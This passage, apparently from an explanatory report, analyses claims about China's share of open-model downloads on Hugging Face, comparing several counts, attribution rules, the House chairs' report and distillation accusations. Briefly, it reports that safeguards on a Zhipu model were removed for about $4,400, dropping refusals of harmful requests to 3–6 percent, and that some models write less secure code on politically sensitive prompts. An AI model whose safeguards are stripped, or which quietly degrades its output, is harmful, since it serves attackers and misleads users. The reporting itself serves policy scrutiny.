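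The study measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure that can be applied to China alone. The index is the sum of the squared market shares. On the study's scale, it runs from almost 0, for a very large number of tiny competitors, to 1, for a monopoly. DeepSeek has 56 percent of the Chinese downloads and Qwen 27 percent, so the index is at least 0.56² + 0.27², or about 0.39. If a single organisation had all the rest, it would be about 0.42. Either score falls between those of a country with two developers of equal size (0.5) and one with three (about 0.33).

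China's first place depends on both Qwen and DeepSeek. Without Qwen, China would have 12.5 percent of downloads, and without DeepSeek only 7.5 percent, less than half the American figure. Even a single model is enough to make the difference. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model from January 2025, received 2.8 percent of the year's downloads, more than twice the gap between the countries. Some of the people who downloaded it would otherwise have picked another Chinese model, so its absence would have reduced China's share by less than the full 2.8 points. Still, one successful release from another company can end a lead this small.

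Kaffee and Longpre, the study's two lead authors, write in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (2025) that China's rise shows that leadership in open models "is not fixed" and can change within a single generation of models. That makes it harder to read one year's ranking as a strategic advance.

No large American company is among the year's ten most downloaded developers, although Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 percent of downloads at their peak. Shakker-Labs, which the annotators labeled American, is in the top ten with 2.5 percent. At least one of its popular uploads is a style add-on for FLUX, like the Indian uploads, so the American total also includes some downloads that stem from FLUX's popularity.

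### Crediting the original maker

The most downloaded developer of the year is lmstudio-community, with 16.4 percent, more than the whole American share. The account belongs to the community around LM Studio, a program for running AI models on one's own computer. It repackages other developers' models for that purpose and trains no well-known model of its own. Much of this work is quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that a model takes up less memory and fits on a laptop. Two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, have 5.4 and 2.6 percent.

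The table of countries credits each download to whoever uploaded that copy of the model. A download of lmstudio-community's copy of a Qwen model therefore counts towards the "international or online" row, not China's. Gensyn, a company that the annotators labelled both international and British, uploaded an especially popular copy of a small Qwen model. That copy has 32.7 million public downloads, about ten times as many as one of DeepSeek's own flagship releases in the same part of the dataset.

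Longpre and colleagues also use a rule called recursive model attribution. They look up which model an upload was adapted from, then which model that one came from, and continue until they reach a model with no known parent. The developer of that original model is credited with the download. If a model has several parents, they follow the first one listed. If it has none, or the parent is no longer public, the uploader keeps the credit.

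In one example from the dataset, a user called Orion-zhen modified a version of Qwen to stop it refusing requests, and another user, mradermacher, compressed the result. A download of the compressed model counts under the ordinary rule for an individual not assigned to any country, but the recursive rule traces it back through Orion-zhen's version to Qwen and counts it for China.

The new rule can also lower China's count. ByteDance's InfiniteYou, for example, builds on FLUX, so its downloads count toward Germany's total. Downloads of the Indian style add-ons do too, which would leave India with rather few.

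The lmstudio-community account alone makes up 16.4 percent of downloads, so the rule could easily change the order of the two leading countries. If American originals were credited with 8 percentage points more of that account's downloads than Chinese ones, China's lead would disappear.

The evidence suggests the opposite. In one run of consecutive rows in the Hugging Face dataset, covering models from February to May 2025, lmstudio-community's copies of Qwen models had about 6.3 million public downloads, compared with about 3.6 million for its copies of Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi combined. These are raw counts from a few months, and they leave out Meta's Llama 3.2, which came out in autumn 2024, so they can only suggest a direction.

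Chinese and American models are more evenly matched among the year's ten most downloaded models. These include a repackaged Chinese video model and a converted Qwen model, which together had 2.1 percent of downloads, and converted versions of the American models Llama and CLIP, which together had 1.8 percent.

The study reports its result under the recursive rule only in a chart and caption. Longpre and colleagues write there that the United States and Europe once dominated, and that unaffiliated users, China and Germany have since become prominent. Germany's appearance makes sense because so many people adapt FLUX. The United States is not on the list of newly prominent groups, which suggests that China stays ahead under this rule, perhaps by more than 1.3 points. But the text gives no percentages, so official media could not have quoted a figure for this result.

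Any such figure would need some care because the dataset contains errors. Three rows list mlx-community's copies of Google's Gemma as descendants of a model from OpenGVLab, a Chinese laboratory, which would wrongly add to China's total. Those copies have 3.4 million public downloads, nearly as many as all of lmstudio-community's Gemma and Phi copies in the same run. The annotators also labelled Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, as an individual user, which lowers China's total by leaving its downloads without a country. An expert who checked about a tenth of the labels found at least 90 percent accuracy in every category, which is respectable for work of this kind, but a few errors in popular models could change a gap of 1.3 points.

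### Wei's sentence and the study's figure

According to Wei, 17.1 percent of the past year's downloads worldwide went to Chinese "open-source large language models". But the study counted only Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 of models created in that year. Of those downloads, 17.1 percent were of models uploaded by organisations headquartered in China.

The clearest mistake is the phrase "large language models", because the study also covers models for images, speech, video and tables of data. Trained annotators described the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 different models in all. Models that generate text received only 20.3 percent of this group's downloads in 2025, while image generators received 23 percent and models that sort text or turn it into numbers for searching received 22.9 percent.

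The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop. The mean was much higher, at 20.8 billion, because of a few very large models.

China's share of language-model downloads alone may have been higher than 17.1 percent, because DeepSeek and Qwen are best known for language models, and Longpre and colleagues attribute China's rise mainly to their reasoning models. The mistake therefore does not necessarily overstate China's share. The study does not give the figure for language models alone, and Wei does not cite another source for it.

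The word may also have come from a translator or an editor who thinks of AI mainly as chatbots. In November, CGTN still used the general term "AI models".

Leaving out the word "new" probably misleads readers more. The Financial Times story kept the word, according to OODA Loop's *China leapfrogs US in global market for ‘open’ AI models*. Someone who reads that China has 17.1 percent of global downloads over the past year will assume the figure covers everything downloaded that year, but the study excludes older models, many of them American, that still attract a large number of downloads. "The past year" was also slightly out of date, because the data ended almost five months before the English article appeared.

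Wei could have cited more impressive figures from the study's public dashboard, which uses less precise public data and shows China far ahead. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) explain in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* that these data include repeat downloads by the same person, who may be reloading a model or trying to inflate its numbers. The dashboard shows 2.7 billion downloads for China alone in 2025, more than the 2.2 billion the study counts for all countries over five years. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* wrongly presents the dashboard's figures, 44.2 percent for China and 27.9 percent for the United States, as the study's own finding.

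Removing the repeats thus goes with a much smaller Chinese lead. Wei chose the more careful count, and the less flattering one.

### Less openness about training data

Wei's sentence uses "open source" loosely. In the study's data, the share of downloads going to models whose makers disclose nothing about their training data was 9.8 percent up to 2022, then rose to 23.4 percent in 2023, 31.6 percent in 2024 and 43.1 percent in 2025, when it passed the share for models with public training data for the first time.

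Licences have also become more restrictive. Models whose licences allow open use fell from 81.4 percent of downloads to 55.1 percent over the same years, and Meta now requires people to accept its conditions before they can download Llama.

Part of the apparent fall in disclosure probably comes from the growing share of copied models and the way the annotators judged them. For an adapted model, they looked only at the data used in the adaptation. Under their instructions, for example, a model derived from BERT, whose training data are public, counts as "not disclosed" if its maker mentions no further data. Compressing a model through quantization often requires no new training data, and quantized models rose from 3.8 percent of downloads in 2024 to 12.2 percent in 2025.

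The spread of quantized models cannot explain the whole decline in training-data disclosure, because disclosure had already dropped by 20 points in 2023, when such models were still rare. The authors also don't break down disclosure by country. DeepSeek and Qwen release weights without the training data, so their success presumably added to the decline, as did the success of Llama and other Western models.

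### Economic power, usage share and national strength

Like Wei, Longpre and colleagues saw more in the figures than popularity on a website. In their original summary, they describe "a fundamental rebalancing of economic power", and they refer to market power throughout the paper. They call the most recent phase of open AI "the Sino-Multimodal Period". A reader who saw only these passages could reasonably think the study had measured countries' economic weight.

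Kaffee and Longpre went further in their December essay, two weeks after the first press reports. They treat downloads as evidence of how people adopt AI and build it into products, and write that Chinese models became "global defaults almost overnight". They also call open-source AI one of the main arenas of geopolitical competition. This is in tension with the study's warning against "nationalistic narratives", though one can believe that countries compete over open models without wanting research to favor one of them.

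Even so, the essay does not support Wei's conclusion. Kaffee and Longpre argue that influence now comes from many sources, including hobbyists, small online groups and people who repackage models, and that governments overlook them because they watch only the biggest companies. They also see a strength in Europe's smaller share, since universities and non-profits contribute more of it. They say nothing about the overall strength of China's AI industry.

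The original paper's authors advise using download data for broad trends and relative popularity over time, "rather than precise numerical designations of economic concentration". By that standard, the data support the finding that China rose from a minor position to roughly the American level, but not its exact lead of 1.3 points. The paper is also slightly inconsistent at that level of detail, giving the American share as 15.8 percent in the table and 15.7 percent in the discussion.

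Longpre and colleagues are much more cautious in the revision, which existed by June 2026. They replaced the "rebalancing of economic power" with a rebalancing of "usage share", and they now call Hugging Face downloads the most comprehensive long-term measure of adoption instead of "by far" the most reliable one. They describe downloads as a proxy for attention and reuse on one platform, and state that downloads do not directly measure deployment, revenue or the number of requests that programs send to a model.

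They also note limits to the national figures. The history omits models that their owners have since deleted or made private. A headquarters location cannot represent a team spread over several countries, and a repackaged model may be weak evidence of where its uploader's country stands in AI research. They therefore want readers to treat the comparison as one between the headquarters of organisations, not as a full account of which countries' people build open models.

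In the revision, the authors "explicitly caution against interpreting" national download shares as direct measures of "geopolitical strength, commercial value, or downstream social impact". That sentence comes close to a direct reply to Wei, though it names nobody. Wei may not have been able to read it in January, but the advice to stick to broad trends had been in the paper since November.

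## How Western governments and analysts read the same lead

American officials and Western analysts mostly accept that China leads in open models, and some consider the lead more important than Wei does. They disagree with People's Daily, and with one another, about what caused it and what effects it will have.

Their best argument is that when a free model works well, developers start from it and build their tools, habits and later products around it. If that happens in enough companies, a small lead in downloads could turn into influence over how the world builds AI, even while American companies keep the best models. This could happen even if China's lead in 2025 was narrow and its AI industry is weaker overall than Wei suggests.

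### The first loop: downloads and derivatives

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Ngor Luong is a senior policy analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper came out in March, the same month as Minister Li's claim to first place.

The first loop Luong describes is in software. A Chinese developer releases a model's weights under a permissive licence and charges little for the version it hosts itself. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, a quarter of the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on a composite of benchmarks. Programmers download the cheap model, adapt it and upload their own versions. Other developers, including rival Chinese ones, build on those versions and release better models, which attract more users.

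For example, ByteDance fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models to describe video clips instead of paying to train a model from scratch. The resulting model, Tarsier2-Recap-7b, was the most downloaded on Hugging Face in late 2025, while Alibaba's original was fifth.

Luong also finds that the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 to 337 between 2022 and 2025, while the number of American ones rose from 213 to 622. By the end of 2025, developers had uploaded over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, more than of any Western model family.

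Ni Guangnan claimed on CGTN that 80 percent of American AI start-ups use Chinese open models. Luong attributes what is probably the same figure to a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and calls it a rough estimate.

There is good evidence that people adopt and adapt Chinese models, but weaker evidence that these adaptations help the original developers. ByteDance clearly gained from Alibaba's work. Alibaba, however, gains from 100,000 derivatives only if its engineers learn something from them that improves the next Qwen.

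The loop is also open to everyone. American companies can download the same weights, and Chinese developers have used American ones. According to reports Luong cites, Meta moved away from open releases partly because it feared that DeepSeek and others had used its Llama models to catch up.

### The second loop: factories and data

The second loop takes place in factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer takes a small open model, fine-tunes it on pictures from its own production line and runs it on a modest computer nearby. The cameras keep recording, so the manufacturer collects thousands of new examples of good and faulty parts that competitors can't find on the web. It trains a better version on them, gives that version harder work and collects richer data.

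Small models connect the two loops. The first loop supplies a growing stock of cheap models to adapt, and China's huge manufacturing sector supplies places to use them. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can do most of the routine work in AI agent systems at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of the largest ones.

Luong's main warning to Congress is that American export controls could work as intended without affecting the second loop. The controls restrict the advanced chips that developers need to train the largest models, but a model that checks car parts for scratches does not need those chips.

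Luong's clearest example is a factory in Guangdong that uses AI and high-definition cameras to inspect quality. The system cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than one million yuan (about $140,000) a year, a modest amount. This shows that AI can be useful in a factory, which is the first half of the loop, but Luong does not show that the factory's data then produced a better model.

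Companies often choose open weights to keep their data to themselves, so Alibaba learns nothing from a factory that uses Qwen unless the factory decides to share its data. The loop can still work inside one company, but it can't improve Chinese AI as a whole unless somebody pools the data.

Luong acknowledges that this is hard. China's data security law limits sharing. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the model developer Zhipu (Z.ai), wrote in People's Daily in April 2025 that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". The government has responded with a national data agency, data-sharing platforms and accounting rules that let companies list data as an asset on their balance sheets. The second loop depends heavily on whether these measures work.

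### Where Luong and Wei part

Luong and Wei give similar accounts, in which the government encourages companies to use AI in real workplaces and the companies get better at it by doing so. Luong adds that this use produces data, and treats AI Plus as the policy that made widespread adoption the organising principle of Chinese AI. That gives the government more credit than People's Daily did in November.

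Wei and Luong differ most on what the lead means. Wei sees the download share as a result of China's existing strength, while Luong sees it as a possible source of future strength. Luong writes that American models remain slightly more capable and that American products still lead in most kinds of application. Luong also leaves open whether China chose openness or fell back on it because it was short of chips.

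Wei presents the spread of Chinese AI as help for other countries. Luong sees a risk of "long-term dependency on infrastructure with embedded censorship and potential security vulnerabilities". Luong also sees an unequal exchange, in which Chinese models on Hugging Face benefit from feedback and adaptations worldwide while Chinese law restricts the data that can leave China.

An American commission and CAICT, a Chinese ministry's institute, agree on the mechanism. Their agreement is some evidence for it, but less than it seems, because both have reasons to see China's strategy as more coherent and effective than it may be. The commission's job is to warn Congress about China, and CAICT's parent ministry promotes the industry.

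### The House chairs' report

Two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, took a harsher view in November. They had spent seven months investigating American companies that use Chinese open models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published their report on 20 November. The House Select Committee on China (2026) titled its press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*.

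The chairs focused on three companies, and their findings are much more specific than anything in Wei's article. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only when an independent developer worked it out.

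Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures would not include their use of Chinese models. Download counts would reflect very little of it.

The chairs mainly fear dependence on Chinese developers. They point to a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and to researchers at a state academy who wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They say state money helps Chinese developers bear heavy losses until foreign companies rely on them, and that the developers then change the terms. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

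Some Western analysts compare China's lead in open-source AI downloads with the earlier spread of telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

The chairs also warn about security, citing an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model can build complete cyberattacks on its own. The model's safeguards offer little protection because anyone with the weights can remove them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog's summary of part of the report, removing them cost about $4,400 and cut the model's refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. The chairs cite other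 researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive subjects.

They add that a Chinese military tender in July required DeepSeek for a cyber training centre, and that American companies use some of the same model families as the Chinese armed forces. This is weaker evidence because any army can download DeepSeek.

The chairs made 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They want an American programme to develop open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want the government to give American developers computing power and use their models, according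 to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

Treasury and White House officials have discussed a milder step, making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

The comparison with Huawei is the weakest part of the chairs' case. A carrier that wants to replace Huawei equipment has to send workers up masts to swap it out. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever Alibaba or the Chinese government decides, and can often switch to another model fairly easily. DoorDash said it could take up to six months to replace one model that is part of a larger system, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

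The chairs' claim that Chinese models are hard to trace is better supported. Cursor's customers could not avoid a Chinese model they did not know they were using. Companies may also come to depend on future Chinese releases, because last year's weights will not stay competitive for long. That risk is serious only if companies have no good alternative, so of the recommendations, an American open-weight programme best fits the evidence.

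### Training on American models' answers

The chairs also write that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap." They mean distillation, in which a developer puts many difficult questions to a strong model, keeps the best answers and trains a cheaper model to produce similar ones.

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say the companies evaded access restrictions and broke the American developers' terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

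DeepSeek and Qwen account for most of the 17.1 percent, so if the agencies' accusation is right, part of what Wei took as a sign of Chinese strength came from American research.

China's foreign ministry rejected the charge as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

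Both sides do borrow. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points to prominent American developers that now build products on Chinese open models. But Moonshot published its weights for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. The ministry's reply therefore counts against the idea that learning from a rival's model is always theft, but it does not answer the complaint about broken terms and evaded restrictions.

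At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. They made no firm commitments.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. Reuters found no document in which the government told companies to distil American models. But in January 2026 eight agencies issued a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation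 as a way to spread AI through industry. The package is part of the AI Plus drive that Wei praised that month.

It is much more certain that distillation happened than that it explains China's progress. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

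The agencies allege that the six companies took "billions of tokens", but that quantity does not show how much effect the tokens had. Luong reports that Alibaba trained a single model, Qwen3-Max, on 36 trillion tokens. Even 36 billion would be only a thousandth of that. But a worked solution to a hard problem can teach a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text, so a small quantity might have a large effect.

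Luong's paper also fits poorly with the chairs' version. Luong credits Chinese developers with real advances, particularly DeepSeek's role in popularizing large mixture-of-experts models, and says the chip shortage encouraged experimentation.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last, partly because American companies are getting better at detecting distillation. His argument suggests a rough test. If Chinese models depend mainly on distillation, they should fall back as American companies block more of it. If they keep pace, Chinese developers' own work probably matters more than the official told Reuters.

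### Different races

Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, takes a calmer view in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). It argues that China and the United States are running "very different races", so it is hard to judge which has the better strategy. China spreads efficient models that are free or cheap. The leading American companies keep theirs closed, partly for security, as they pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

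Chatham House also connects the models to diplomacy. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, all from the Global South, according to the institute. It argues that China's attempt to lead on AI rules would attract little support without models that people around the world already use. Wei also ended with China's role in making rules, but did not explain how it related to downloads. Chatham House offers a plausible link, though it does not show that any government joined because of the models.

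The idea of separate races helps explain how both countries can claim to be ahead, but they still compete for many of the same customers. Airbnb, for example, could have paid an American company for its support assistant. The two strategies also overlap more than before, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 was in the top three on one capability index in August and Nvidia now releases open models.

Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. The House chairs treat such restrictions as the point at which foreign users become trapped, but Chatham House expects them to make Chinese models less attractive. Chatham House's view seems more likely while companies can switch models as easily as DoorDash says it can.

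### Xinhua's reply

Chinese state media began answering the critics before the September accusation. In early August, Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who called the House inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

On 29 August, Xinhua made the broader case for Chinese models in *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026), a commentary that People's Daily Online republished. The commentary cites more than 10 billion downloads, five Chinese models at the top of OpenRouter's list in July, and customers such as Airbnb and Pinterest. Its best argument is that open weights give developers control, because they can adapt the model and keep the data at home. Xinhua compares this to building a house instead of renting a room in someone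 else's.

Xinhua and its critics hardly disagree about why companies choose Chinese models. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairs recognised that the models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation.

However, Xinhua's main example does not fit its comparison very well. Xinhua reports that weather services in more than 40 countries have used MAZU, a Chinese early-warning system, through the cloud, and that seven countries have customised versions. Most of those countries are closer to renting than to building, because they would lose access if China stopped the service, whereas Airbnb would still have its copy of Qwen.

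The commentary also overstates the significance of a letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other American companies. Xinhua writes that American industry now defends the same models that politicians call a threat. But by Xinhua's own account, the companies asked policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Leaving those models unrestricted would protect Chinese ones, but also the ones that Nvidia and Meta release.

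Xinhua ends by predicting that "threat" narratives will collapse as downloads and the number of satisfied users grow. Popularity is reasonable evidence that the models are useful, but it does not address the chairs' security concerns, because a flaw in a popular model affects more people.

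## Whether other counts confirm the lead, and whether downloads measure use

Every later count puts Chinese open models ahead of American ones, and most show a wider lead than the 1.3 points in the MIT–Hugging Face study. China's share ranges from 17 to 56 percent, mainly because of different methods for handling repeat downloads and uploaders with no identified country. Almost all of the counts use Hugging Face's data, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate data sources would be.

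OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many AI models, measures use more directly by counting the tokens each model processes. Chinese models lead there too. But OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI traffic, and most of its leading models are not the most downloaded ones.

### Repeat downloads and the dashboard

In the study's public dashboard, which includes repeat downloads, China has 44.2 percent of downloads of recent models in 2025 and the United States has 27.9 percent. Including repeats also lowers the share that goes to uploaders without a country. Individual users and international or online groups have 57.6 percent of downloads in the study, compared with 21.1 percent in the dashboard table that The Decoder reproduced.

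This is probably because people download these uploads in different ways. Someone who installs a model through LM Studio fetches it once and keeps the file, as Praas and colleagues point out, while a company's servers may fetch a small Qwen model from Alibaba's own account every time they restart. Removing repeat downloads therefore greatly reduces Alibaba's count but hardly changes the LM Studio community's, so the community's share rises. Removing repeats also favours large models. Small Qwen2.5 models had more than 750 million downloads in the public data for 2025, but DeepSeek-R1 does much better without repeats.

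Neither method is clearly right, because the logs don't show whether a download came from a server reloading Qwen for waiting customers or from a test script. In their revision, Longpre and colleagues defend counting one download per user per day as a compromise, because activity repeated over many days is often the best available sign of continuing use.

### Why 17.1 and 41 percent can both be right

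Hugging Face (2026) put China's share of the past year's downloads at 41 percent in its Spring 2026 report on open-source AI, published on 17 March. The report's text gives no American share, but *China is winning the open source AI race*, a short summary on the programmers' news site daily.dev, puts it at 36.5 percent and dates the period from February 2025 to February 2026.

China's share probably did not more than double in six months, even though the reported figures rose from 17.1 to 41 percent. Leaving uploaders without a country out of the study's total gives China 40.3 percent and the United States 37.3 percent, very close to the Spring figures.

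Hugging Face did not explain what total its 41 percent for China is a share of. It can hardly be all downloads in 2025, because the same report attributes 39 percent of those to independent or unaffiliated developers. Adding that to China's 41 percent and the United States' 36.5 percent gives 116.5 percent.

Hugging Face may have left these developers out of the national comparison, or it may have used raw downloads, where the dashboard shows they matter much less. The first explanation fits the numbers better. If it is correct, China went from 8 percent more downloads than the United States to 12 percent more, a modest gain.

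Chinese state media dropped these qualifications. On 31 July CCTV reported that Chinese models had 41 percent of the "global total", but the figure covers only Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*, the platform's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was more careful and called it the largest share of any single country on the platform.

### The ATOM Report on language models

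Wei's phrase "large language models" fits the count in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) better than the one Wei cited. *The ATOM Report* counts downloads of about 1,500 prominent open models that produce text, and leaves out image generators and models that only sort or index text. From November 2023 to March 2026, the Chinese models were downloaded 1.15 billion times (56 percent of the total), the American ones 723 million times (35 percent) and the European ones 163 million times. The total includes only models from known developers, so it has no large group of models without a country.

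Lambert and Brand find that China overtook the United States in late July 2025 and led by only 23 million downloads at the start of August. The MIT–Hugging Face study also found the two countries nearly level, although it used very different rules. By March the gap had grown to 428 million. Wei's January figure was therefore already out of date and understated China's lead at the time.

Part of that growth may come from a change in method. For data up to July 2025, Lambert and Brand removed days on which a model's downloads jumped far outside their normal range. From August they added each month's downloads without this filter. This gives more weight to the later months, when China was ahead, than to the earlier ones, when Meta's Llama models were ahead.

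But the filter cannot explain the whole lead. In February 2026, when the same rule applied to every developer, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads and the next eight major developers had 71.2 million combined.

Qwen accounts for 942 million of China's 1.15 billion downloads, or 82 percent. All other Chinese developers together have about 208 million, less than a third of the American total. China's lead also depends on very few companies in the MIT–Hugging Face study, but there DeepSeek had twice as many downloads as Qwen.

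Small models account for much of Qwen's total. Six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February, about as many as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and programmers load it more often in automated tests.

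One measure compares models only with others of similar size. It divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth-placed model in its size class at the same age, so a score of 1 means level with tenth place. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 20.3 after 180 days. DeepSeek V3.2, in a larger class, stayed below 1 throughout, although Zhipu's GLM-5 in that same class scored 20.2 after 30 days. By this measure, American developers can still produce the most successful large models.

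The four national counts compare as follows.

| Count | Period | Downloads included | China | United States | Chinese downloads per 100 American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Aug 2024 to Aug 2025 | Recent models, one per user per day | 17.1% | 15.8% | 108 |
| The study's dashboard | 2025 | Recent models, with repeats | 44.2% | 27.9% | 158 |
| Hugging Face, Spring report | Feb 2025 to Feb 2026 | Not stated | 41% | 36.5% | 112 |
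| Lambert and Brand | Nov 2023 to Mar 2026 | About 1,500 language models, with repeats | 56% | 35% | 159 |

The last column is the fairest comparison because it does not depend on how many other uploaders are in the total. China has nearly 60 percent more downloads than the United States in both counts known to include repeats, and 8 percent more in the count that limits them. The apparent size of the lead therefore depends heavily on whether repeated downloads of small models count as use.

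### Qwen's 2 billion and 3 billion

Hugging Face published another report on 14 August that compared companies. From January to July 2026, users of the platform downloaded Qwen models about 2.045 billion times, Google's models 418 million times and Meta's 227 million times. Qwen's figure is more than three times the two American companies' combined total, though the comparison leaves out OpenAI, Nvidia and other American developers.

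News reports the same week also gave Qwen more than 3 billion downloads, but differed on the period covered. Bloomberg's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) said Qwen had reached the total "in the past six months". *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), in Global Times, repeated this and credited the number to Hugging Face.

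The 3 billion figure comes from an Alibaba statement about cumulative downloads across platforms, as eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* reports. A China Daily article gives the same explanation and adds that Hugging Face's numbers exclude sites such as ModelScope, a Chinese platform for sharing models. China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, republished the article as *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

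The download counts support this reading. According to Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen had about 790 million downloads on Hugging Face by the end of January. Adding the 2.045 billion, which also includes January, gives at most about 2.8 billion by the end of July. The two sources may not cover exactly the same models, but a cumulative total of 3 billion fits well if a few hundred million came from other sites.

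### The industry ministry's 10 billion

In July, Global Times reported the industry ministry's figure of 10 billion downloads without naming the sites, dates or method behind it. *中国AI发展趋势前瞻*, a Xinhua article that the Guiyang newspaper printed in January, had already listed the same figure among China's AI achievements of 2025, also without a source. Qwen alone gained about 2 billion more downloads on Hugging Face between then and the end of July. If the January figure was right, the July figure should have been about 12 billion or more. "More than 10 billion" would still have been true, but it looks more like a milestone that officials kept repeating than a running total.

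The 10 billion figure is more than four times the 2.2 billion downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted for all countries. The larger figure had been published by January, so the two are only five months apart, and growth probably explains little of the difference.

Repeat downloads explain much more. The dashboard, which includes them, implies about 6.1 billion downloads worldwide in 2025 alone, of which China's share was 2.7 billion. It leaves out models more than a year old, and counting those, earlier years and Chinese websites would raise the total further.

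Even so, the 10 billion figure is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's own total. Qwen is by far the most downloaded Chinese family, and in August Alibaba claimed just over 3 billion downloads for it across all platforms. Other Chinese models would have to account for nearly 7 billion more, but Lambert and Brand count only 128 million by January for DeepSeek, the other major family.

The ministry may have included copies and adaptations that other people uploaded, or counted each file in a model's folder separately. Either could explain the figure, but would also mean it can't be compared with the other counts. Until the ministry explains its method, the 10 billion figure is weak evidence.

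### Adapted models

A derivative model is better evidence of use than a download, because someone had to adapt the original and upload the result. Qwen also leads by this measure, but by a smaller margin. It had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face in August, 1.8 times the 82,506 for Google's models, while its downloads were almost five times Google's.

The number of Qwen derivatives also depends on the definition. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 when it included every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August.

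Hugging Face's narrower count at least looks consistent over time. Its August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, put growth at 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate the total should have passed 170,000 by the end of November, and 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) reports that it did.

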